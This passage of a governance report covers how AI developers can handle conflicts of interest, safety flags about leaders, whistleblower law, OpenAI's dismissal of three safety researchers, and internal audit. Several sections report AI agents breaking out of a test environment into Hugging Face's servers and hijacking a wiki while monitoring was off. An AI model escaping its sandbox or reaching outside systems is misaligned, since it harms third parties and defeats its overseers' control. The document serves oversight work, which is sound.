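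The leader must not decide when the recusal rule applies. Carnegie Mellon University's *Conflicts of Interest* describes a study in which physicians and financial planners supported a conflict-of-interest policy as long as it covered the other profession. People with no stake in either profession thought both policies were reasonable. Recusal has probably failed if the recused leader chose the substitute, saw the drafts, or has never had a substitute disagree with them.

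Divestment, or selling the shares, looks more thorough, but in the worked example a partial sale does not change the decision of a leader who cares only about money. It does help with a leader who also has a conscience, because conscience then counts for more relative to the remaining shares. After a full sale, a leader loses nothing by delay and still dreads a disaster, so he or she may want to delay at any level of risk. That may suit a person whose only job is to raise objections, but somebody else then has to weigh the benefits of going ahead. Divestment also leaves in place ambition, friendship and the belief in leading, and a founder with special voting shares can sell most of a stake and keep control.

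If leaders can't sell their shares for five years, they can't profit from a launch and leave before the harm appears. In the example, this deferral would bring the threshold back from 1% to 0.5%, but it couldn't get close to 0.045% because the leader still can't lose more than the shares. To close the gap, the company would have to add a fixed sum, about ten times the value of the shares, that the leader would forfeit in a disaster, and no company could offer a founder that much. For the head of safety, a simpler method is to replace shares with cash that doesn't depend on the company's value, and to defer part of it until later tests show whether the safety assessments were accurate.

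A separate reporting line protects the people who produce the evidence, though it does not change the chief executive's interests. The board, rather than the chief executive, appoints the head of safety, sets that person's pay and decides on dismissal, and no product manager rates an evaluator. This arrangement has the best experimental support, at least by analogy, because the Gujarat reform also stopped the party under review from choosing and paying its assessor. A developer could copy more of the reform by paying evaluators a flat rate, assigning them to models at random, and having a second team repeat a random fifth of their tests. The same principle applies to paying outside evaluators.

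For a junior evaluator, this would remove the $45,000 penalty that raised the threshold to 5.5%. It would do little about authorship or loyalty, since evaluators may still be judging a test they built or a model their friends trained. The change can also be purely formal. If the board sets the head of safety's pay on the chief executive's recommendation, the head of safety still in effect reports to the chief executive. The quickest way to find out is to ask who wrote the head of safety's last appraisal.

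## Handling a safety flag, above all one that concerns a leader

Even a head of safety who reports to the board can act only on the warnings they receive. A safety flag usually goes first to a manager, who may own shares, have a launch date to meet, or have made the decision at issue. That manager can stop the flag from having any effect without lying. An overseer therefore has to track the flag from the moment somebody notices a problem until the board hears about it.

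### From the first warning to the board

Suppose an engineer finds that someone turned off monitoring for six hours during an internal test of a new model. The logs show that the chief executive asked for this because the monitoring slowed the test and the launch was three weeks away. The engineer worries that the model could have reached outside systems without anyone noticing.

The engineer noticed this only because they could read the logs. A leader who wants fewer flags can restrict that access or cancel a test that seems likely to give an awkward result. Restricting access leaves a trace in the permission records, and cancelling a test leaves a difference between the test plan and the tests that staff ran.

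Next, the engineer has to record the concern. A manager may suggest talking in person instead, but a conversation leaves no record except a calendar entry. It is safer for the engineer to write the flag in their own words, with the date and the evidence. The recipient can still weaken the flag by sending it to the chief executive's office for comment before anyone has secured the logs, but the list of people who opened the file will show that this happened.

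Triage means deciding how serious a flag is and who should deal with it. At this stage, the recipient can reclassify the engineer's flag as a complaint about slow tests. The description is accurate because the test was slow, but it sends the flag to people who fix slow tests. The sign to look for is a category or severity rating that changed without new evidence.

The person who receives a safety flag can narrow the question during the investigation. Suppose an engineer asks whether a model could have got out unnoticed while its monitoring was off. The recipient might instead investigate whether turning off the monitoring broke a written rule, correctly find that no such rule existed, and close the case without answering the engineer's question. An overseer can catch this by comparing the original flag with the final report.

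Delaying the investigation of a flag works just as well as rejecting the flag, and nobody has to reject it. An investigation that ends a week after the launch can no longer affect the decision to launch. One late finding means little, but a series of flags that all closed shortly after launches is suspicious.

The most damaging response is to treat the flag as a personnel matter, for example by opening a disciplinary case over why the engineer who raised it was reading the chief executive's requests. Confidentiality then gives the company a legitimate reason to tell colleagues and directors very little. The engineer may have broken a rule on access, but that doesn't make the model any safer. The overseer should check whether the disciplinary case began after the flag, who opened it, and whether anybody kept investigating the danger.

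Finally, the company replies to the engineer and reports to the board. If the reply is only "We have looked into this and taken appropriate steps," the engineer can't tell which question the company answered. Directors have the same problem with a board paper that lists only fourteen concerns raised and fourteen resolved. They should see the original text of any flag about an officer of the company.

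All of these moves also have innocent explanations. Many flags really are about slow tests, and careful investigations take time. A director can get better evidence by having someone outside management rate a random sample of closed flags without seeing the original ratings, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' readings. If the two sets of ratings agree on most flags but the outsider rates those about senior people as more serious, seniority probably influenced the original ratings.

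### Two cases at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. Staff may have seen the underlying problem much earlier. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 29. The Democrats, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

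This account is third-hand, so it can't establish how specific the warnings were or what else the executives considered. If it is right, the flag reached people who could act on it, and they responded to a question about safety by citing the launch schedule. OpenAI has since said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the attack. A replay makes a monitor look better than it is, because the designers already know what happened. Still, the result suggests that better monitoring was possible and that the two employees had identified the right problem.

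The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter did not mention the warnings. A director could ask whether anyone on the board knew about them before July. If the directors first read about them in a newspaper, the last step in handling the flag, telling the board, never happened.

In the second case, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months but did not disclose it until independent researchers did (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents. Without a deadline, each further week of waiting is easy to defend, since there is nearly always something left to check.

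### The channels that developers publish

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2025) listed three ways for staff to raise concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the engineer in the example cannot name a rule that the chief executive broke, the natural place for the flag is the forum, which Anthropic does not describe as anonymous.

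Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets staff report non-compliance anonymously or by name and choose who receives the report. The recipients include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. The company promises to investigate promptly, document the report and its findings, and protect the person who made it from retaliation. Its quarterly updates to the board also cover unsubstantiated reports, so management can't keep a complaint from the directors by dismissing it.

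But the board may learn of a report late. Anthropic promises to notify it promptly only after determining that the report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. Prompt notice isn't required while an investigation is unfinished, however long it takes. If a report is made just after a quarterly update, the board might not learn of it until the next one about three months later, which is long enough to launch a model.

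The larger gap is that the policy doesn't require complaints about the chief executive to reach a board member, as it does for complaints about the RSO. The alternative recipient only has to be an executive outside the RSO's reporting line, and most executives report to the chief executive. A director should check whether Anthropic's more detailed internal procedure names a recipient for complaints about the chief executive. If it doesn't, the board could add a few words to the existing rule to cover them.

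Anthropic has also promised to share each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Anyone among them who raised a flag, or heard about one, can check whether the report addresses it.

OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline for staff since 2024. Some of its researchers have also gone to directors informally, which is useful but works only for people who know one. At OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI alike, the questions are how soon a director sees the original report and who receives a report about the chief executive.

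#### Contracts that keep people quiet

Agreements that staff have signed can also discourage them from using a reporting channel. One example is a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. In May 2024, OpenAI dropped a policy that cancelled the equity of former staff who spoke out against the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024). Under that policy, a former engineer with $900,000 in shares could have lost them all by giving one critical interview.

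Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage anyone from publicly raising safety concerns. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause will not cover safety concerns or stop people from revealing that it exists, which matters because outsiders can't object to a clause they have never heard of. But the promise doesn't mention confidentiality duties. A former employee could presumably say that a launch was unsafe but not publish the test results that would prove it.

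### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The dismissals show how hard it can be to tell retaliation for a safety flag from ordinary discipline. Before joining OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had led a paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. At OpenAI, they argued against new designs in which models would write out less of that reasoning. Both also worked on the Hugging Face case, where Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, had signed an open letter calling for slower AI development.

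The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside safety researcher, whom Balesni identifies as Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. The security team found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

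METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the Hugging Face logs, so some of Korbak's contact with him was for work. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

#### What each side claims

OpenAI told AFP that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures (*OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). In a later statement, it described a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' own account and denied that the firings were about raising safety concerns (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). It also said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees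 question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

All three deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. CNBC (2026) reports that both believe their communication with evaluators was the cause. The Indian Express also quotes Korbak giving a slightly different explanation, that OpenAI fired him for months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

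Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake, and reported it immediately. But OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks she did wrong.

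In an open letter to OpenAI's safety overseers, the three also denied being the source of the article about Astra. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they claim to have coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

#### What remains unknown

Neither side has published the messages or the rules in question, so outsiders don't know what information the researchers shared, whether it was confidential, or whether it related to the article. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI has not explained what the further breach of trust was.

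Some of this silence is reasonable. An employer has to respect its former staff's privacy, and it can't publicly repeat a secret to prove that someone revealed it. But the researchers say OpenAI gave them nothing in writing, and neither reason would explain that.

On September 11, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. He was still employed for weeks afterwards, which doesn't fit very well with the simplest theory of retaliation, that OpenAI fires people who criticise it. But a company has less reason to punish public complaints than a campaign against a more powerful model design, which could deprive it of a lead over its rivals.

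In an earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for alleged leaks, according to Woo and Palazzolo (2024), in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He claims he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board, which the blogger thezvi finds credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Two disputed cases make a pattern more plausible, but safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so a company that enforced its secrecy rules evenly might still fire a disproportionate number of them.

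An employee can commit a real breach and still be the target of retaliation. Leaders may search a critic's phone for something they would never have looked for on anyone else's, or dismiss a critic for something that would earn a colleague a warning. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could test for this by comparing the three researchers with the other employees whom the security team questioned, to see whether anyone else used Signal with outsiders and kept their job. The committee could also ask for the rules as they stood in August, and find out who proposed the dismissals and whether that person had argued with the researchers about model design. Because the messages were set to disappear, OpenAI may be unable to show what the researchers sent, and the researchers may be unable to show that they sent nothing secret.

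The dismissals have probably made other staff more cautious, whatever the reason for them. Korbak and Balesni both say former colleagues are afraid to talk to outside groups. Both men have a stake in the matter and are relaying what others told them, but their claim is easy to believe, because employees who don't know why the three were dismissed can't know what to avoid. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would take the company little effort.

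The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. That doesn't seem to have happened. OpenAI later said it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood, although METR said the company redacted some of the findings it could share. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three researchers had shared and why sharing it was a fireable offence.

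### What whistleblower law protects

The law probably didn't protect the researchers when they contacted outside groups. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal think tank LawAI, as saying that existing law generally protects California whistleblowers when they report to the government or inside the company, but not when they go to private groups or the press.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds specific protection for people who work on AI safety. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a wider bill, has been before Congress since May 2025. In the European Union, the general Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

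| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's rules for developers | Security gaps, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws |
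| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| What it leaves out | The press, outside evaluators, and most staff outside safety work | The press and outside evaluators | Dangers that break none of the listed laws |

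SB 53 may not protect the engineer who found the monitoring turned off. They may not have a safety job, and six unmonitored hours may not amount to a "specific and substantial" danger of catastrophe. California defines a catastrophe as roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The federal bill fits somewhat better because it would protect employees in any job and would cover a report that the company failed to respond properly to a danger, though that danger must also be substantial and specific.

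California's SB 53 protects only a narrow list of people, but it includes a safeguard for flags about leaders. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must offer safety staff an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses. Anthropic's published policy does not spell out this exclusion for complaints about its chief executive. The safeguard is only partial because the law doesn't require an independent investigator, and an investigator who works for the chief executive may well tell him about the complaint.

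Under the law, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This could matter for the three researchers. Korbak warned colleagues about monitoring, and Balesni took his proposal to a senior executive and a board member. The law might protect those internal warnings even if it does not protect messages to Greenblatt, provided the warnings described a serious enough danger. A court would then have to decide why OpenAI fired the researchers.

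Bullock thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection. A private group has no power to make a developer fix anything, and if the law protected disclosures to every such group, a company could hardly keep a secret. But a government office may have no one who can understand the warning, while an outside group like METR does. A reasonable compromise would be to protect disclosures to evaluators that a government has licensed and bound to secrecy.

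The European rules go furthest. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. A person can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public. But most of the largest developers do their research in the United States, where a researcher may find it difficult to rely on European law.

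### A procedure for a flag about the chief executive

None of these laws specifies how a company should investigate its own leader. A board could adopt a procedure like the one below, which uses the engineer's flag as an example. Nobody has tested these deadlines at an AI developer, and another company could sensibly choose different ones.

1. The engineer sends the flag through a system that delivers it unchanged to two people outside the chief executive's control, such as an independent director and a law firm hired by the board. The head of internal audit could be one of them if that post reports to the board. With two recipients, neither can quietly shelve it.
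2. Within two working days, the director acknowledges the flag and writes down the question to investigate. The engineer can correct the wording, which makes it harder to narrow.
3. The director has the logs copied before the chief executive learns of the flag. The chief executive is never told who raised it.
4. Within five working days, the director decides how urgent the flag is. If a launch or a training run could make the danger worse, the director can hold it for ten working days. Only the board can extend the hold.
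5. An investigator whom the chief executive did not choose answers two separate questions: is there a danger, and did the chief executive act improperly? The chief executive can respond to both but does not see drafts.
6. The independent directors read the original flag with the findings, decide without the chief executive in the room, and record their reasons and any dissent.
7. The engineer gets monthly updates and a final answer with reasons, and can appeal once to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
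8. For a year, nobody can dismiss or demote the engineer, or cut their pay, without the director's written consent.

The fifth step is to consider separately whether the chief executive acted in good faith and whether the monitoring has a dangerous gap, because people tend to merge the two questions. The chief executive may have acted in good faith and still left a gap, and directors who like the chief executive will find it easier to fix the gap if they don't have to call anyone dishonest first.

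The last step would have helped in October whichever side is right. OpenAI would have had to put its allegation in writing and show the evidence to a director, who could see secrets the company can't publish. If the breach was serious, the director would have agreed to the dismissals, and OpenAI could now cite the director's agreement.

This procedure fails if the chief executive chose the director, or if the director has no technical help and has to ask management to interpret the logs. If nobody flags a leader, it could be because leaders behave well or because staff are afraid to report them. An anonymous survey can help to tell which, by asking staff whether they would use the channel and what they think would happen to them if they did.

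### Leaks and false accusations

Executives may object that open channels invite leaks, and leaks can harm safety as well as business. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's article about Astra confused, but he also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. Publishing a technique that makes models more powerful and less readable could encourage rivals to copy it.

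A safety flag to a director doesn't need to leave the company. For contacts with outsiders, the best protection is a list of what staff may not share. The Wall Street Journal reports that when Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access much like that of employees, it told its own staff to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. With such a list, staff know before they speak what they must keep confidential, and a company that fires someone for sharing it can name the category. Closing internal channels may well cause more leaks, because people who think nobody inside will listen have more reason to call a reporter.

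False accusations are a real problem too, but a manageable one. Suppose a company receives 60 flags a year, of which three are serious. If it spends two days screening each flag and 20 days investigating each of the ten most worrying, it will need 320 working days, or about one and a half people's time for the year. A developer with thousands of employees can easily spare that to find the three serious flags.

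A false accusation harms a leader more than the loss of a few working days, so the chief executive gets to respond, and the directors should keep an unproven allegation confidential. The company should punish someone who knowingly invents a charge but not someone who makes an honest mistake, since an engineer usually sees only part of what happened. Some employees may also raise a flag because they expect to lose their job and want the year of protection. The director can check when the manager's complaints about the engineer's work began. If they began months before the flag, the director should consent to the dismissal quickly and still have someone investigate the flag.

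## Setting up an internal audit that reports past the chief executive

Internal audit is a unit inside the company that tests whether the company's controls work and reports to the board rather than to management. Its staff can review last year's release decisions even if nobody has complained about them, whereas a procedure for safety flags starts only when somebody notices a problem and is willing to report it.

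### The three lines model

Most listed companies divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The first line is the people who run the work and are responsible for its risks. At an AI developer, these are the researchers who train a model and the managers who turn it into a product. The second line, such as a risk or compliance department, helps the first manage those risks and challenges it when it manages them badly. Both lines are part of management. The third line, internal audit, tests the work of the other two on the board's behalf.

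*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could apply the three-lines model. Under Schuett's definitions, a safety team that reports to the chief executive is at most a second line. It can assess an AI model's dangers, recommend safeguards and argue against a launch. But it can't give the board an independent account of how the chief executive treated its advice, because the chief executive controls its budget and its members' careers. It also can't audit its own tests, even if the board appoints the head of safety.

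Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) belonged to the first line or the second. The RSO approves releases, which is first-line work, and also checks whether colleagues follow the policy, which is second-line work. Either way, the RSO's decisions are for an auditor to examine.

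The main argument for adding a third line is that directors know too little. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that non-executive directors work part-time and learn about risks from the executives they oversee, who may tell them what they want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the risk estimates it gets from the chief risk officer. Auditors could also attend the meetings where staff interpret test results, challenge interpretations that seem too convenient, and check whether people follow the safety framework in substance or only meet its formal requirements.

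Schuett's cautionary example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because some members felt he had withheld important information from them. A board that suspects its chief executive of withholding information needs another way to get it. Schuett doesn't claim that an internal audit would have changed the outcome, and the public facts wouldn't support that claim.

### What to audit

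In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write that internal auditors can test the model, the systems around it, or how people make decisions about it.

| | Model | Surrounding systems | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors test | Whether tests for dangerous abilities and filters on harmful output are reliable | Access to unreleased models, logging, monitoring and incident response | Release gates, escalation, overrides and board oversight |
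| Cost | High, because few people have the skills | Medium, because ordinary IT auditors can do much of it | Low, because it relies on documents and interviews |
| How soon findings go out of date | Quickly, as people find new ways round the safeguards | More slowly | Slowest |
| What the audit can miss | Whether someone could steal the model | How dangerous the model is, and whether the company should have released it | Whether the technical safeguards work |

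Governance audits bear most directly on executives because they cover the points at which a chief executive acts personally: release gates, which a model can't pass without somebody's approval; escalation, which means taking a problem to someone more senior; and overrides, which are decisions to go ahead against advice or a rule. A model audit might show that an engineer's test was poor, but it wouldn't show that the chief executive knew this and launched anyway.

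Governance audits are also the cheapest kind, so a developer can't easily refuse one because of cost. But decisions can look orderly on paper while the technology fails. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known software flaws unpatched until attackers exploited them in 2017. A governance audit should therefore include a few technical checks. For example, Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing the digital fingerprint of the model the safety team tested with that of the model the company released, which would show whether the team's approval applies to the released model.

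### Staff, frequency and access

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do everything, or keep a small internal team that brings in specialists. Its own auditors know how the company works, can follow up on old findings, and don't need to take confidential information outside it. But outsiders may doubt their independence, and auditors recruited from the safety team may have to judge controls they helped design. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs access to more sensitive information and may be lenient with a client that also buys its consulting services.

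Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can call in outside specialists. That seems right for a developer, mainly because the head of audit can handle the most sensitive material personally and give the specialists only what they need. The main drawback is that each side may assume the other has checked something. A company can also change its arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced its whole audit function in 2018, later shared it with an outside provider, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

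An outside audit firm's independence depends partly on who chooses and pays it. In the Gujarat experiment, outside auditors misreported pollution when the plants they audited chose and paid them. If the chief executive hires the audit firm and decides whether to renew its contract, an employee appointed by the board may well be more independent than the firm.

Auditors in other industries usually review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so a developer could release three between yearly audits. Auditing everything quarterly would take a lot of the safety staff's time away from safety work. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest yearly audits for governance, more frequent ones for whatever changes fastest, and rapid reviews of six to eight weeks after an incident or another unexpected change. Revising the list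 of planned audits takes less work than carrying them out, so the board can reconsider the list every quarter.

Some checks can run continuously. A developer could have software alert the head of audit whenever somebody opens a model to a new group of users without a recorded approval. The auditors would have to check that the software works and that nobody under the chief executive can switch it off.

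A reluctant executive can obstruct an audit most easily by restricting access on security grounds, because the concern is partly valid. A leaked copy of a model could do great harm. For technical audits, a company can reduce this risk by having auditors work in a sealed computer environment, or by limiting their time and number of queries. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, access to the hidden reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, with limits on time and queries.

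This argument is much weaker for a governance audit, which mostly needs minutes, recommendations, incident records and interviews. Some of these are sensitive because they reveal how staff get round the rules, but the auditor needs them for the same reason. Without them, the auditor can only confirm that a procedure looks sensible as written. If the company refuses access, the auditor should report that the conclusion gives only limited assurance, explain why, and tell the board who refused.

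### An audit of a release gate

In an invented example, a developer's rules let the chief executive release a model against the advice of its safety committee, as long as someone records the reason. In one year, the company makes 40 decisions about public launches and internal deployments. In four of them, the chief executive overrides the committee and nobody records why.

The auditor first needs a complete list of release decisions. If the chief executive's office supplies the list, it may leave out the ones that matter. It is safer to build the list from the access logs, which show each time the company opened a model to new users. The logs also reveal releases on which the safety committee gave no advice. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed its leaders to make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. An auditor who looked only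 for overridden recommendations would miss such decisions.

Suppose the auditor picks 10 of the 40 decisions at random. The audit finds nothing if all four unexplained overrides are among the 30 that the auditor leaves out. The chance of that is 30/40 for the first one, 29/39 for the second if the first has escaped, and so on:

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

A sample of 10 therefore misses all four about 30% of the time. With a sample of 20, the chance is

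20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. That may sound good enough, but it depends on there being four. If there was only one unexplained override, a sample of 20 would miss it half the time, and one bad release can be enough to cause a disaster. With so few decisions the auditor should read them all. At half a day each, this would take 20 working days, whereas the illustrative plan in Gomez and colleagues allows 80 to 100 days for a single audit. Random samples make more sense for larger sets, such as thousands of alerts from a monitoring system.

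If the auditor has sampled 20 and found two unexplained overrides, the next step is to check the other 20. For each override, the auditor then asks for

- the committee's recommendation as it was first written, with any dissent
- the test results that were available on the day
- the messages between the chief executive and the committee
- the record of who opened the model to users, and when.

The auditor also interviews the committee's members without the chief executive present. A missing reason doesn't prove that a decision was bad. For example, the committee may have wanted another week to finish its paperwork, and the chief executive may have sensibly refused. If the chief executive supplies a reason during the audit, the auditor should record it with the date it was given, because everyone already knows how the launch turned out.

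Auditors can use the same files to answer a second question that Gomez and colleagues suggest, which is whether the safety framework ever stopped or substantially changed a release. If it never did in 40 decisions, the safety check may be a formality, even if every form is complete.

The written finding should include a severity rating, the facts, the possible consequences, a recommendation, management's reply, and the name of the person who must fix the problem, with a deadline. Here the auditor might recommend that the release software block a model's release until someone enters a reason for the override. The person responsible for the fix shouldn't be the chief executive or anyone the chief executive can tell to drop it.

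The independent directors, or the board's audit committee if it has no executives on it, should get the full finding at the same time as the chief executive. If the auditor shows the chief executive a draft first, the two will probably negotiate over the wording, and the directors will never see the original. The chief executive can have five working days to point out errors of fact, and any reply goes to the directors alongside the original text. The directors then decide what to do about the finding.

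### Keeping the head of audit independent

A head of audit who reports to the board may still depend on the chief executive. Gomez and colleagues want the board to approve the audit plan and auditors to have no incentives tied to developing or releasing models. They don't specify who should appoint, pay or dismiss the head of audit. The independent directors have to make those decisions if the audit is to cover the chief executive.

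The head of audit, like the head of safety, should be paid in cash, not shares. The directors should also set the audit unit's budget, because an executive who can't dismiss the head of audit can still leave the unit without staff. The directors should hear directly from the head of audit before that person is dismissed. Barring the head of audit from management jobs at the company for a couple of years after leaving the role also helps, because few people will write a harsh finding about their next boss.

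The chief executive should be able to comment on the audit plan, and may know better than anyone which parts of the company have changed. But the directors need to see both the head of audit's first draft and the final version, so that if an audit of overrides has been dropped, they can ask who removed it.

The head of audit should meet the independent directors every quarter with no executive in the room, even when there is nothing to discuss. If they meet only on request, the chief executive will take a request as a sign that something is wrong, and the head of audit will hesitate to make one.

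### The limits, and the evidence from other industries

Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and delayed the model by more weeks or months. He argues that such a delay could be in the developer's own interest, because rushed products can be expensive. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a demonstration. The concern about delay applies mostly to audits of a model before its release, since an audit of last year's overrides doesn't delay anything.

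Schuett also concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. The signs are usually small, such as audits that cover expenses and data centres but never the chief executive's decisions, findings that become milder between draft and final version, or private meetings that keep getting cancelled. He recommends using outside auditors as well, because a chief executive would then have to influence both groups.

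Finally, he concedes that an audit depends on the people doing it, and few people know both AI and auditing. He suggests hiring specialists in each field and training them in the other. Auditing release decisions takes less technical knowledge than auditing a model, but the auditor still has to judge whether the committee's objection was serious.

There is little evidence that internal audit catches misconduct by executives elsewhere. Schuett looked for studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk and found no good ones. There is some research on internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceived rather than actual risk. Other studies Schuett cites found that internal audit helps to prevent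 and detect fraud.

None of this research looks specifically at top executives, and the results probably don't fully apply to them, because an auditor investigating a junior employee's invoices usually has the chief executive's support. Schuett also cites research in which internal auditors seemed to team up with management instead of monitoring it, and complaints that they intervene too late.

In a 2021 survey of heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions said they had adopted the model. Its popularity doesn't show that it works, because banks also had scandals and crises while using it. Schuett counts these failures as only weak evidence against the model, since the banks may have applied it badly. The case for internal audit at an AI developer therefore rests mainly on the argument that directors need their own source of information, and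 on the evidence from Gujarat about who should choose and pay assessors. These seem enough to justify a small unit, since a governance audit costs little, but not enough for a board to become less vigilant once it has one.

### Which developers have one

In his 2024 article, Schuett wrote that, judging by public information, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. Two years earlier, he had found that the big technology companies, including Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, did seem to have internal audit teams, but that these often neglected AI's risks to society. It therefore matters whether a company's auditors examine its decisions about dangerous models.

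In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to independent internal audit, although it was unclear whether the auditors would assess the risks or only the paperwork. Anthropic got 25% because it promised internal compliance reviews and independent validation of its risk assessments but did not name an audit unit. Google DeepMind and xAI got 10%. Seven companies got zero, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. These scores measure written promises, so a company with a zero may still have auditors who look at AI.

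In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it meets its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). For companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, those duties now include assigning responsibility for this kind of assurance. The framework provides for continuing legal and compliance reviews and an assessment of the framework itself at least once a year, but it does not mention an internal audit unit or specify who carries out the yearly assessment. Material changes to the framework go to the Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI does not commit to sending the committee the results of the reviews. Legal and compliance staff normally belong to the second line, so on the published evidence OpenAI has no third line for safety.

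Public documents don't make clear whether Anthropic has set up an audit unit since Stelling and colleagues scored an earlier version of its policy. Anthropic has promised a yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures, but that can't replace auditors who are there all year. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority".

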